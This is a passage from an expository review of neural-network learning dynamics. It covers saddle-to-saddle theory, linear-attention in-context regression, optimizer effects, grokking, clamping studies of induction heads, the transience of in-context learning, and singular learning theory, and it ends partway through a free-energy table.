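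Saxe and colleagues chose starting weights that give each mode its own direction in the hidden layer, so that the modes don't interfere. Two numbers then describe each mode: the strength $a$ of its connection from the input to the hidden layer, and the strength $b$ of its connection from there to the output. They follow

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = b(s-ab),\qquad \tau\frac{db}{dt} = a(s-ab).$$

The bracket is what the network still has to learn. The other layer's strength multiplies it, so each layer learns slowly while its partner is weak. The difference $a^2-b^2$ never changes during training, which means that two strengths that both start near zero stay nearly equal. With $a=b$, and $u=ab$ for the mode's overall strength, the product rule gives

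$$\tau\frac{du}{dt} = (a^2+b^2)(s-u) = 2u(s-u).$$

This growth is logistic, so it is slow at first, then fast, then slow again near the limit. Without a hidden layer, the equation would be $\tau\,du/dt = s-u$, and every mode would reach half its final strength at 0.69τ, whatever its size. The stages therefore come from multiplying one layer's weights by another's.

A mode that starts at strength $u_0$ reaches half its final strength at

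$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\left(\frac{s}{u_0}-1\right).$$

If two modes of sizes 4 and 1 both start at 0.001, the large one reaches half its final size at τ ln(3,999)/8, or about 1.04τ, and the small one at τ ln(999)/2, or about 3.45τ.

| Time | Strength of large mode (limit 4) | Strength of small mode (limit 1) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 17.0 |
| 1.0τ | 1.71 | 0.007 | 6.2 |
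| 1.5τ | 3.90 | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| 2.0τ | 4.00 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 3.5τ | 4.00 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| 5.0τ | 4.00 | 0.96 | 0.002 |

The error falls from 17 to about 1, hardly changes for a while, and then falls again. During the plateau, the network has learned one mode almost perfectly and the other barely at all. $W_2W_1$ is then close to a matrix of *rank* one (the rank is the number of modes a matrix contains), the simplest kind of nonzero matrix.

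Gradient descent produces this behaviour even though the algorithm includes no notion of a strategy. Someone who saw only the behaviour might still think the network had tried a simple rule, found it inadequate and moved on to a better one. *Stage-like Emergence of Task Strategies in Animals and in Neural Networks* (Boyd-Meredith, Holobetz and Saxe, 2025) raises the same issue about people and animals, who often seem to go through a series of strategies as they learn a task. They may be testing hypotheses, but similar stages can also arise without hypothesis testing.

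Nothing in the derivation penalizes complexity. The network learns the large mode first because that mode is stronger, and on its own it is no simpler than the small one. Simplicity does enter through the choice to start with weights near zero, because the network then outputs almost nothing, which is the simplest solution. If both modes start at 0.1 instead, the stages overlap. The modes reach half their strength at 0.46τ and 1.10τ, and the small mode is already at 22% of its strength when the large one is halfway.

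Saxe and colleagues also ran simulations with small random starting weights, so that the modes did compete. The data described 32 items arranged in a family tree. The learning curves kept their shape but were somewhat delayed. A network with tanh units, whose output levels off for large inputs, behaved similarly on the same data. Saxe and colleagues caution that this agreement is "likely to be problem dependent" and expect the solution to fail once the units leave their nearly linear range.

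### From saddle to saddle

On each plateau, the weights are near a *saddle point*, where the loss surface is level but falls away in some directions and rises in others, like a mountain pass. The slope near such a point is tiny, so gradient descent takes a long time to leave. In the two-mode example, learning can stall in four states: with neither mode learned, only the large one, only the small one, or both. Training starts near the state with neither, passes the state with only the large mode, and ends with both, without ever coming near the state with only the small mode.

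Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, explain why many kinds of network reach their saddles in order of complexity. They prove that if a small network has stopped learning, a larger network that contains it plus an idle unit has stopped too. For the larger network, this point is usually a saddle, because the idle unit could reduce the loss. They also prove that two units with identical weights receive identical updates, so they stay identical, which keeps a large network behaving like a smaller one. Training can therefore pass from the best solution with one effective unit to the best with two, and so on.

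A unit can be a neuron, a convolutional filter (a small pattern detector that a network slides across an image) or an attention head, so "simple" means something different for each design. During training, linear networks gain rank, networks of ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs) gain bends in an otherwise straight function, and attention layers gain heads. This notion of simplicity differs from the compressed file size that Wurgaft and colleagues used, and the two may rank solutions differently.

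The theorems show that a path from simple to complex solutions exists. The argument that training follows this path is partly heuristic and is worked out in detail for two-layer networks. According to the argument, the stages have different causes in different designs. In linear networks, the data cause them because strong modes grow faster than weak ones. In linear attention, a simplified form of attention, chance differences in the starting weights can be enough to cause them. A head's strength initially grows at a rate proportional to its square, so a head that starts at 0.02 starts growing rapidly in half the time it takes one that starts at 0.01.

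Deeper nonlinear networks are much harder to analyse. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes saddle-to-saddle learning throughout training in such networks as an open problem. Most results concern how training leaves the first saddle. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) shows that the best direction out of this saddle has one dominant mode in the deeper layers, which is consistent with a simple first step.

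Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, calculate how long a network takes to leave the first saddle when its first $r$ layers start with weights of a small size $\varepsilon$ and the rest start at ordinary size. With two small layers, the time grows like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. With three, it grows like $1/\varepsilon$, so cutting the starting weights in those layers to a tenth makes it about ten times as long. The total number of layers matters much less. Their result also limits the stage-by-stage picture, because when the network has a single output, the features of the target leave the first saddle together, in proportions that the target and the inputs fix in advance.

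### In-context regression with linear attention

An attention head computes its matching scores with *key* and *query* weights, and its *value* weights determine what it passes on. Ordinary attention uses the softmax function to convert the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. *Linear attention* omits softmax, but its output is still a nonlinear function of its input.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, trained one layer of it on a noise-free version of the regression task, in which it predicts the target of one new input $x_q$ from $N$ pairs of $x_n$ and $y_n = w\cdot x_n$. Every sequence has a new hidden vector $w$, so there is no list of tasks to memorize. After setting to zero the weights that the task doesn't need, they could write the prediction of a network with $H$ heads as

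$$\hat{y} = \sum_{i=1}^{H} v_i\,\beta^{\top}U_i\,x_q,\qquad \beta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}y_nx_n.$$

The vector $\beta$ is a crude estimate of $w$. It is distorted if the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, and the matrices $U_i$ learn to correct this distortion.

Each $U_i$ is the product of a head's key and query weights. Theorists often merge these weights and train $U_i$ as a single matrix. The prediction then contains two trainable factors, $v_i$ and $U_i$, and the network is equivalent to a two-layer linear network whose inputs are products of $\beta$ and $x_q$. The analysis of Saxe and colleagues therefore applies almost directly. Because the network has one output, it has only one mode to learn, so the loss has one plateau and one sudden drop.

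Real transformers keep key and query weights separate. In the simplest version, $U_i = k_iq_i^{\top}$, so the prediction contains three trainable factors. Suppose that the inputs vary in $D$ independent directions (here $D$ is not the number of tasks), with variances $\lambda_1 > \lambda_2 > \dots > \lambda_D$. There are then $2^D$ different solutions at which learning can stall, one for every subset of the directions. Starting from small weights, training visits only $D+1$ of them, in order of decreasing variance. At each drop in the loss, one head grows and lines up with the next direction. For long contexts, its strength follows approximately

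$$\tau\frac{dv}{dt} = \lambda^2v^2 - \lambda^3v^5.$$

While $v$ is small, only the first term matters, and the head's strength starts to grow rapidly after about $\tau/(\lambda^2v_0)$, where $v_0$ is its starting value. In one example from the paper, the variances are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so a head with the same starting strength takes 16 times as long to learn the weakest direction as the strongest. With long contexts, the loss would start at 1.0 and plateau at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 before reaching zero.

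The kind of regression the network performs changes during training. On the plateau after the second drop, for instance, it uses only the two directions in which the inputs vary most, a method called *principal component regression*. After the last drop, it performs something close to ordinary least-squares regression on all the directions.

With at least $D$ heads, the merged and separate versions can represent exactly the same functions. They receive the same data, minimize the same loss and end at the same solution. Their paths to it differ only because gradient descent adjusts different factors. Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025) study a third case in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*. For much of their analysis, they combine all the weights of a linear-attention network into one matrix and train it directly.

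| What gradient descent adjusts | Loss when weights start near zero |
|---|---|
| One matrix for value, key and query weights | Falls at once, without a plateau |
| Value weights and merged key–query matrices | One plateau, then one drop |
| Value, key and query weights, with one key–query pair per head | A series of plateaus, one drop per direction |

An explanation based only on the data, the loss and the complexity of the finished function would not predict these differences. Even the number of key and query pairs in each head affects how many plateaus appear. In a task with eight directions, heads with one pair each gave eight plateaus, while heads with four pairs gave only two obvious ones. All the pairs in a head share a value weight, and once that weight has grown, the remaining pairs learn quickly.

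The equations also explain why the timing of the drops varies between runs. The waiting time depends on the random starting strength of each head, and the variation accumulates, so later drops are less predictable than earlier ones. Zhang, Singh and colleagues repeated the comparison with softmax attention and again found one drop with merged weights and several with separate ones, although the loss kept falling slowly between drops instead of staying flat. This is good evidence that the effect does not depend on leaving out softmax, though the networks still had only one layer.

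Bordelon and colleagues found that if the inputs have the same variances throughout training, the network's weights store a correction for those particular variances. The network then does well on new hidden vectors but badly when the inputs vary in different directions. So a network can generalize across tasks and still depend on a memorized fact about its training data. Its behaviour on the training distribution would not reveal this dependence. When the researchers changed the directions from one sequence to the next, the network had to learn a more general procedure, and extra layers became useful.

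### Task diversity and shifting attention

In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) use the equations for linear attention to explain why mixing several kinds of task can shorten the initial plateau. They define diversity as the number of different families the hidden vectors come from, not the number of tasks in a fixed list. Each family uses some of the available directions, and the families overlap.

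Suppose two families each use eight of 12 directions, with four in common. If each family has a total variance of 1, spread evenly, then over the whole training set each shared direction has a variance of 1/8 and each of the others has 1/16. A single family covering all 12 would have a variance of 1/12 in each. Mixing the families therefore concentrates the signal in the shared directions, so the network learns those first. It then learns the rest rapidly, plausibly for the same reason that extra pairs in a head learn rapidly once their value weight has grown.

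The derivation relies on special starting weights and an assumed form for the solution, but Kwon and colleagues also saw the shorter plateau when they trained a GPT-2 model, a standard multilayer transformer, on such mixtures. Their result explains faster learning but explains little about the task-diversity threshold, because they draw new hidden vectors throughout training and the network never has a list to memorize.

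*Focus and Dilution*, by Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), keeps softmax and replaces regression with prediction of the next item in a sequence. The sequences come from a Markov chain with one common item and many rare ones. Starting from small weights, the network first learns how common each item is and uses these frequencies to predict the next item, regardless of context. Its attention weights hardly change during this phase because their gradient is zero when all the weights are zero.

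Once the network has learned the frequencies, it is at a second saddle and can leave it only if attention grows. Attention first concentrates on the common item. This changes the numbers that represent each item, which gradually weakens the concentration. Small differences between the rare items then let the network start to distinguish them, and the cycle begins again. The derivation is for one layer and an artificial process, but Chen and colleagues report the same stages and cycles in experiments on Wikipedia text and a collection of simple children's stories.

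### Changing the optimizer

An *optimizer* is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. All the derivations above use plain gradient descent, but developers of large models mostly use other rules. Muon is one that has spread quickly. It splits the update to each weight matrix into modes, as in the decomposition of $\Sigma$, and makes them all the same size, so weak modes get as large a step as strong ones.

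Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, work out how this affects the order of learning. They use a simplified Muon without momentum, the usual practice of carrying over part of the previous step. In a deep linear network, $a$ and $b$ now grow at a constant rate regardless of the mode's size, a result they credit to Vasudeva and colleagues. In suitable units, both equal $t$, so the mode's strength is $u = t^2$ and it reaches its limit at $t = \sqrt{s}$. In the two-mode example, both modes grow together, with no plateau where the network has learned only one of them. The small mode finishes at time 1 and the large one at time 2.

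Linear attention changes in a similar way. Under gradient descent, heads learn one after another, and the time to learn a direction is proportional to $1/\lambda^2$, where $\lambda$ is the variance along that direction. Simplified Muon changes the learning time to be proportional to $1/\lambda^{1/3}$, and the heads all learn at the same time. A direction with a quarter of the variance of another takes about 1.6 times as long to learn with simplified Muon, compared with 16 times as long with gradient descent. The proof assumes one head per direction and starting weights that already line up with the directions.

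The experiments test whether this affects what networks learn. In one, a network had to connect seven input sources to seven output sources through a shared layer. Each input source had its own code for the same four numbers, and the correct answer depended only on the number. Training covered 14 of the 49 possible pairs of sources. Networks trained with gradient descent and with simplified Muon both fitted the training data perfectly, but the first learned the common rule and also got the remaining pairs right, while the second memorized the pairs it had seen.

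Dragutinović and colleagues then trained two two-layer softmax transformers, one with gradient descent and one with the full version of Muon, to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. The network trained by gradient descent could also count in steps of −2, which it had not seen in training, nearly as well as in steps of 2, but the one trained with Muon did poorly at this.

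Muon can also generalize better than gradient descent. In another experiment, a network had to recognize handwritten digits in images where the position of one pixel also revealed the answer. When the pixel was faint, gradient descent relied on the digit for longer and did better on images without the pixel. When the pixel was brighter, Muon did better on those images, because the pixel was now the strongest clue and gradient descent learned it first. Learning one thing at a time helps if the strongest pattern in the data is the one that generalizes.

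The tasks are small, and the researchers concede that they designed some of them to hide part of the data. They have not tested large models, which are so unstable to train by plain gradient descent that a direct comparison would be difficult. Still, the results are a problem for any account that predicts a network's strategy from the data alone. The formula of Wurgaft and colleagues has no term for the optimizer. Refitting its parameters could probably account for a change of optimizer, but the formula does not predict their new values.

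### From the equations to ordinary training

These explanations also assume very small steps and very small starting weights, and both assumptions matter for ordinary networks. Ordinary training takes larger steps based on random batches of data. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization*, also from 2026, argues that such steps can erase some of the starting weights' influence, which gradient flow tends to preserve. Predictions that depend on the exact starting weights are therefore less reliable than predictions about the order of learning.

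The plateaus also depend on the size of the starting weights. When Zhang, Singh and colleagues increased it, the plateaus shortened, and at the largest size they tried, the loss decayed smoothly. They note that practical starting weights often fall between the extremes, where the loss curves look like a mixture of plateaus and smooth decay. The lack of visible plateaus in a real training run is therefore not strong evidence against the theory, though it makes the theory harder to test.

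A larger gap is that the solved models of in-context regression don't explain transience, in which a network loses an ability it had learned. In these models, each stage adds to the one before, and the network gets steadily better at new tasks drawn from the same distribution. It would lose an ability only if something it learned later interfered. Zhang, Singh and colleagues began to study this case by giving some of the training sequences the same hidden vector, so that memorizing the vector would help. The network then developed both in-context and in-weights learning. But the weights they had set to zero now mattered, the prediction gained several extra terms, and they did not solve the new equations.

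Turnbull and Simon's analysis of a learner with fixed features does include such interference, but it leaves out the product of trainable layers, which produced the plateaus. Nguyen and Reddy address the competition between generalizing and memorizing more directly, with a two-parameter model.

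## Training explained by circuits

Following a network's circuits from checkpoint to checkpoint can reveal changes that don't show in its behaviour. The loss can stay flat while an important part of the network develops, and two strategies that seem to compete may share parts. Researchers can also experiment on the parts by removing one, replacing it with a copy from an earlier checkpoint, or holding it fixed while the rest of the network trains.

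### Gradual growth behind a sudden jump

The best-known example of this approach concerns *grokking*, in which a network memorizes its training data and only much later, often suddenly, begins to solve new problems. This is the reverse of transience. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network soon got all the training sums right, but its accuracy on the others stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the data, when it rose to nearly 100%.

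The researchers worked out by hand how the finished network adds. It represents each number as a rotation around a circle and combines the two rotations. It then scores every candidate answer $c$ by adding up waves of the form

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

for five values of $k$: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Every wave peaks at the right answer, but one wave alone would barely separate it from some wrong ones. With $k=14$, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. With $k=35$, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. When the researchers removed the five frequencies from the network's output, its performance fell to chance. Removing all the others slightly improved it.

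Once Nanda and colleagues knew the circuit, they could look for it earlier in training. They used two *progress measures*, which are quantities that change smoothly before a sudden change in behaviour: the loss with only the five frequencies left in the output, and the loss on the training data with only those five removed. A network that has memorized its answers should hardly depend on the five frequencies, so the second loss rises as the network comes to rely on the circuit.

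The network memorized the data in the first 1,400 passes. Over the next 8,000, the ordinary training and test losses hardly changed, but the circuit grew and gradually replaced the memorized answers. Test accuracy then jumped while a penalty on large weights was removing what remained of the memorized solution. The penalty favours the circuit because the circuit needs smaller weights. Without this penalty or some similar constraint, the networks did not grok.

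Researchers usually derive progress measures from the finished circuit and then apply them to earlier checkpoints, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, so they could not have used the measures to predict the jump. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict when the jump will happen. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) also objects to work on modular addition on the grounds that the fact that waves can represent the task doesn't show that gradient descent must find them. Transformers learn at least two different algorithms for the task, according to work described in *Clustering and Alignment* (2024). *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) supplies some of the missing theory by using gradient flow to explain how the waves emerge in a simplified two-layer network, and *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) identifies the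 overall size of the weights as a cause of the length of the delay before the jump.

### Holding parts fixed during training

A progress measure also can't establish cause and effect, since two parts may grow together without either driving the other. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) introduces *clamping*, a method that holds one part of the network at its ideal behaviour throughout training to see how the rest learns. The idea comes from optogenetics, which neuroscientists use to control chosen brain cells with light.

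They applied it to the circuit that contains the induction head. Each training sequence contained two labeled images, followed by a query image that matched one of them. The labels changed at random from sequence to sequence, so the network had to copy the correct label from the context. The circuit needs two layers of attention. In the first layer, a *previous-token head* adds information about each image to the label that follows it. In the second, the induction head compares the query with this information, finds the label that follows the matching image, and copies it to the output.

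The networks plateaued at 50% accuracy, giving equal weight to the two labels in the context, and then quickly rose to 99.99%. Singh and colleagues clamped different steps and traced the sudden rise to three parts that have to form together: passing on the image in the first layer, matching it to the query in the second, and copying the label. When everything else was in place from the start, copying improved smoothly and matching improved almost smoothly. When several parts had to form at once, the plateau returned.

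A small model explains why. Suppose that each part has a single strength, and that the product $abc$ has to reach a target $s$. Gradient flow on the squared error then gives

$$\frac{da}{dt} = bc\,(s-abc),$$

and similar equations for $b$ and $c$. If all three start near zero, they all grow slowly at first, as the layers of a deep linear network do. If $b$ and $c$ are at their final values from the start, $a$ approaches its own final value exponentially, with no plateau.

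The same model shows how a progress measure can mislead. One could take checkpoints from ordinary training, insert the correct $b$ and $c$ into each, and use the remaining loss to track $a$. But $a$ would still seem to appear suddenly, because the actual $b$ and $c$ were small during training and slowed its learning. Only a training run with $b$ and $c$ clamped reveals that $a$ is easy to learn on its own. Singh and colleagues found the same discrepancy for the copying step in their transformer.

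Clamping also distinguished two causes of delay that look the same in the loss curve. Training on more image classes lengthened the plateau by slowing the matching step, while adding more labels lengthened it by slowing the copying step.

Removing part of a network can understate how much it contributes. Removing the strongest induction head reduced the finished network's accuracy by only about 1%, even though accuracy was 98% with that head alone in the second layer. The weaker heads did the same job and could together replace it. When the researchers clamped the first layer's weights to those of a trained network, the second layer learned much faster if both networks had started from the same random weights. Otherwise, it had to learn to read information that the first layer stored in an unfamiliar form. The researchers therefore clamped the signals passing between parts instead of the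 weights.

### The strategy that replaces copying

The 2023 experiments on transience found that networks first copy labels from the context and later rely on what they have memorized. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues reproduced this in a network small enough to analyze in detail (*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, 2025). The network has two layers of eight attention heads and no MLP layers. The data contain 12,800 classes of handwritten characters, with 20 images each, and many classes are flipped or rotated versions of others. Each sequence again consists of two labeled images and a query, and one of the labeled images always belongs to the query's class. Every class now keeps the same label throughout training, so copying and memorizing both work.

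Four tests separate the strategies.

| Test | What the context contains | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| In-context | An image of the query's class, with 0 and 1 as labels | Copying the label of the matching image |
| In-weights | No image of the query's class, and not its label | Recalling the label from memory alone |
| Hybrid | The query's label, next to an image of another class | Recalling the label when it is in view |
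| Flip | An image of the query's class, but with the two labels swapped | Which strategy dominates: 100% for copying, 0% for memory |

In-context learning appeared and then faded, as it had in the larger networks. The strategy that replaced it, which Singh and colleagues call *context-constrained in-weights learning*, used memorized information to pick the right label from those in the context. On the hybrid test, the network chose correctly between the two labels in the context almost every time. But it could hardly ever produce the right label when the context didn't include it. Accuracy on the in-weights test reached only 0.08%, compared with about 0.008% for guessing, even in a run 16 times as long as the main one.

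During training, the right label is always in the context, so the hybrid strategy and pure recall give the same answers. An analysis that considered only copying and pure recall could therefore fit the training data perfectly and still be wrong about what the network had learned.

The two strategies coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences. Over that period, accuracy on the flip test fell as the network came to rely less on copying and more on memory.

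To see how the hybrid strategy works, the researchers removed the first layer's contributions one at a time from the trained network. Before any removal, accuracy on the hybrid test was 98.7%, while guessing between the two labels would give 50%.

| What the first layer no longer contributes to | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The output directly | 98.5% |
| The second layer's queries | 95.4% |
| The second layer's values | 59.3% |
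| The second layer's keys | 57.5% |

The second layer's heads produce the answer by attending from the query to its label and copying that label to the output. They need the first layer both to find the label (through the keys) and to pass it on (through the values). This dependence is odd, because a network with only one layer can learn the hybrid strategy just as well. The induction circuit depends on the first layer in the same way, which led Singh and colleagues to suspect that the two strategies share parts.

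### The first layer changes its role

They checked this by combining layers from different checkpoints of one run. First they gave every checkpoint the second layer and output weights from the end of training. This made little difference after the initial plateau, and in-context learning still appeared and faded at about the same times. The final second layer could therefore still be used for copying, even though the network it came from no longer copied. They then combined the first layer from one checkpoint with second layers from later checkpoints. The network behaved roughly as it had at the earlier checkpoint, so the switch from copying to memory happens in the first layer.

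While the network copies, first-layer heads at each label attend to the image just before it. Later, they attend to the label itself. The second layer does much the same thing in both phases. It compares the query with the information the first layer has placed at each label and copies the label that fits best. If that information describes the preceding image, the second layer copies the label of the matching image. If it instead describes the images that usually go with the label, the second layer copies the label that the query's class had in training. The researchers believe that the first layer supplies a typical image of this kind, but they could not verify it directly.

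The two roles compete because a head's attention weights from any one position sum to 1. A head that attends more to the label has less attention left for the image before it.

In *Learning dynamics of emergent in-context learning in transformers*, Singh (2025) treats these swaps as a kind of progress measure. The swaps show what each layer does in ordinary training, but finding out whether one strategy helps the other to form took experiments on training itself.

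### Why copying appears at all

The hybrid strategy seems to help copying form as well as compete with it. If the two only competed, copying should form most easily when it is the only strategy that works. Singh and colleagues tested this by training a network on sequences with randomly reassigned labels, where memorizing was useless, and learning stalled on a long plateau. When they repeated the run with the second layer and output weights clamped to those of the finished network, which mainly used the hybrid strategy, copying formed quickly.

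The finished network had gone through a copying phase, so its second layer might have kept something from that phase. To test this, the researchers trained another network on sequences in which only the hybrid strategy worked, and clamped second layers from various points in that run. Layers from between about 10 million and 32 million sequences allowed copying to form, while earlier and later ones did not. So a second layer learning the hybrid strategy becomes suitable for copying partway through training, even if training never rewarded copying, and later becomes too specialized to support it.

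Networks can learn to copy without this help. Those in the 2024 experiments did so from data that allowed no other strategy, although they had only 50 classes and five labels. Adding classes or labels lengthened the plateau, so the help probably matters most on larger versions of the task.

The hybrid strategy also has to form slowly enough for copying to appear. When the researchers continued training on the ordinary data from early checkpoints of the hybrid-only run, copying appeared for a while, but it never appeared when they started from later checkpoints.

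Two further experiments rule out other explanations. The first tested whether copying was a necessary step towards the hybrid strategy. When the researchers prevented first-layer heads from attending to the previous item, the hybrid strategy still formed about as usual. The second tested whether the network had started, by luck, with something close to a copying circuit. The researchers identified the three first-layer heads that copying depended on. When they retrained the network from the same starting weights with those heads switched off, copying appeared only slightly later.

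On this account, copying comes first because learning the hybrid strategy already builds the second layer that copying needs. The hybrid strategy takes longer because the network must also learn thousands of pairings between classes and labels. The two strategies cooperate in one layer and compete in the other, which Singh and colleagues call *coopetition*, a term from game theory. On the rational account, a general strategy instead leads early because it is simple.

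### A toy model of the two strategies

Singh and colleagues condensed these findings into a toy model with four lists of adjustable numbers. Gradient descent adjusts the lists to lower the loss

$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal{L} ={}& \left(\lVert a^*\otimes b^*\otimes c^* - a\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2+\mu\right)\\ &\times \lVert d^*\otimes b^*\otimes c^* - d\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 + \alpha\lVert a\otimes d\rVert^2.\end{aligned}$$

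Stars mark target values, $\otimes$ means multiplying every number in one list by every number in the next, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squares of the results.

The list $a$ stands for the first layer's role in copying, $d$ for its role in the hybrid strategy, and $b$ and $c$ for the second layer. Each strategy is a product of three lists, so each can have a plateau like the one in the earlier model. Because $b$ and $c$ appear in both products, progress on one strategy helps the other.

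The first part of the loss multiplies the errors of the two strategies, so improving either one lowers it. The constant $\mu$ makes the hybrid strategy preferable in the long run, because perfect copying still leaves this part equal to $\mu$ times the hybrid error, while a perfect hybrid strategy reduces it to zero however bad the copying is.

The last term, $\alpha\lVert a\rVert^2\lVert d\rVert^2$, represents competition in the first layer and is zero only if $a$ or $d$ is zero. When $\mu$ and $\alpha$ are both positive, the loss is lowest when $a$ is zero and the other three lists match their targets. The researchers made $a$ 20 numbers long and $d$ 160 numbers long, since longer lists take longer to learn in this model.

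In most simulations, copying appeared and then faded, and the loss function explains why. Once copying is nearly perfect, $\mu$ still pushes $d$ towards its target. The force holding $a$ in place is proportional to the hybrid error, so it weakens as $d$ improves, while the competition term pushes $a$ towards zero more strongly as $d$ grows.

The researchers built the shared parts, the difference in speed and the long-run preference into the model after observing them, so it is unsurprising that the model reproduces transience. The simulation also produced a more telling result that they had not looked for, in which the hybrid strategy briefly got slightly worse when copying was almost complete. They went back to the transformer's loss curves and found a similar dip, though they do not fully understand it.

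In the model, copying persists when $\mu=0$, because it is learned faster and is no longer worse in the long run. In the real task, copying is probably worse because the network has to match two different images of the same character. Singh and colleagues therefore made the matching image in the context identical to the query. In-context learning then persisted in the two-layer network and showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer transformer with MLP layers, trained on sequences of eight labeled images. The evidence from the larger network is weaker, because in-context learning had not fully faded by the end of the comparison run either.

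This result is useful because it identifies a property of the data that keeps an ability from disappearing. It gives less support to the toy model in particular, because the 2023 paper had already conjectured that imperfect matching puts copying at a disadvantage, and the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues leads to a similar prediction. Under that formula, if the general strategy has no higher loss than memorizing, evidence for memorizing never accumulates and the crossover to memorizing never happens.

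### Costs and a possible alternative

This kind of work takes a lot of effort for each network. Nanda and colleagues needed extensive manual analysis for one small transformer and one arithmetic task. Clamping also requires retraining networks from scratch. This was easy in the 2024 experiments, where an ordinary run took about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop, but it would take a lot of compute for a large model. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) proposes progress measures that don't require analyzing the circuit, but says they are harder to relate to the algorithm a network has learned.

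The analysis of the hybrid strategy is also incomplete, because it is unclear how the network stores 12,800 pairings in a second layer with only eight small heads. On average the heads all seem to do the same thing, but on individual sequences they often attend differently. Sharpening one head's attention made that head more accurate on its own but often made the whole network less accurate. Singh and colleagues suspect that the pairings overlap across the heads in a form of *superposition*, in which a network stores more items than it has separate places for. They describe their evidence as preliminary.

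Their findings may also depend on details of the network. In the two-layer version, in-context learning appeared with only one of the three methods they tried for encoding item positions. In one setting with MLP layers, it faded and then came back, so it is unclear which strategy such a network would end up using.

Singh argues that toy models can be useful even if nobody has derived them from the network, just as Newton's laws are useful even though they are not strictly correct. But Newton's laws make precise predictions about new cases, whereas the toy model predicts the order of events but not when they will happen in a given transformer.

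In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) derive such a competition from a simplified transformer. They study tasks in which the network must find and combine items from its context. They prove that if the weights start as a mixture of certain basic operations, such as attending to the previous position, gradient descent keeps the weights in that form. For a network with two layers and one attention head per layer, 28 numbers describe the mixture. Most of the learning involved only four of these numbers. Three describe an induction circuit, and the fourth describes recall of each item's usual partner from memory. Training only these four gave learning curves close to those of ordinary training.

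In this network, recall forms first and slows copying down. Suppose that a share $r$ of the queries are rare items that the network cannot memorize, and that a share $v$ of the common ones appear with an unusual partner. Once recall is in place, the gradient that builds the induction circuit shrinks to about

$$r+(1-r)v$$

of its former size. With $r=0.1$ and $v=0.2$, that is 28%. On the other 72% of sequences, recall already gives the right answer, so the loss provides almost no reason to learn to copy.

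Recall here goes directly from the query to the output without using the induction circuit, which may be why it only hinders that circuit. In the network that Singh and colleagues studied, memory and copying shared a layer, and each could benefit from the other's progress. The derivation is limited because it treats the value weights as fixed. Musat and colleagues also have not proved that training from ordinary starting weights must lead to the simple form the theory describes, although the trained networks moved towards it.

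## Accounts between the two levels

Wurgaft and colleagues measured the complexity of a strategy by compressing a Python program for it, which doesn't reflect how hard the strategy is for a transformer to carry out. Circuit studies examine the transformer itself but must be redone for each new network. Some researchers combine the two approaches by keeping a general principle, such as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity, and deriving its terms from the network's weights.

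### Complexity as room to move

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed *singular learning theory* for statistical models, such as neural networks, in which many settings of the weights produce the same behaviour. The theory measures the complexity of a solution by how many nearby settings do almost as well.

Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the solution's. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, so does the volume, roughly as

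$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda},$$

and the exponent $\lambda$ is the *local learning coefficient*. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives two small examples. With one weight $w$ and a loss of $w^2$, the good settings form an interval of length $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. In an ordinary bowl-shaped loss, every further weight adds another half. With two weights and a loss of $a^2b^2$, however, the loss is zero whenever either weight is zero. The good settings then form a cross instead of a point, their area shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, and $\lambda$ is still only 1/2.

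That second loss is the loss of the smallest deep linear network, which has output $ab$ and a target of zero. Once $a$ is zero, $b$ can take any value without changing the output. In a larger network, a solution where many weights can vary in this way has a low coefficient, so $2\lambda$ is a rough count of the weights that do affect the output.

A Bayesian learner would keep every setting of the weights in play and give each one a probability according to how well it has predicted the data. After $n$ samples, settings whose average loss exceeds the solution's by much more than $1/n$ have lost almost all their probability. The volume that survives is about $n^{-\lambda}$, and each surviving setting gives the data a probability of about $e^{-nL}$, where $L$ is the solution's average loss. Multiplying the two gives the solution's total support, and the negative logarithm of that is its *free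 energy*:

$$F_n \approx nL + \lambda\log n.$$

The learner puts most of its probability near the solution with the lowest free energy, and that solution can change as $n$ grows. In a made-up example, a memorizing solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a general one and a coefficient 50 higher.

| Samples $n$ | Memorizing's advantage in loss, $0.01n$ | Its complexity penalty, $50\log n$ | Favoured solution |
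|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 345 | General |
| 10,000 | 100 | 461 | General |
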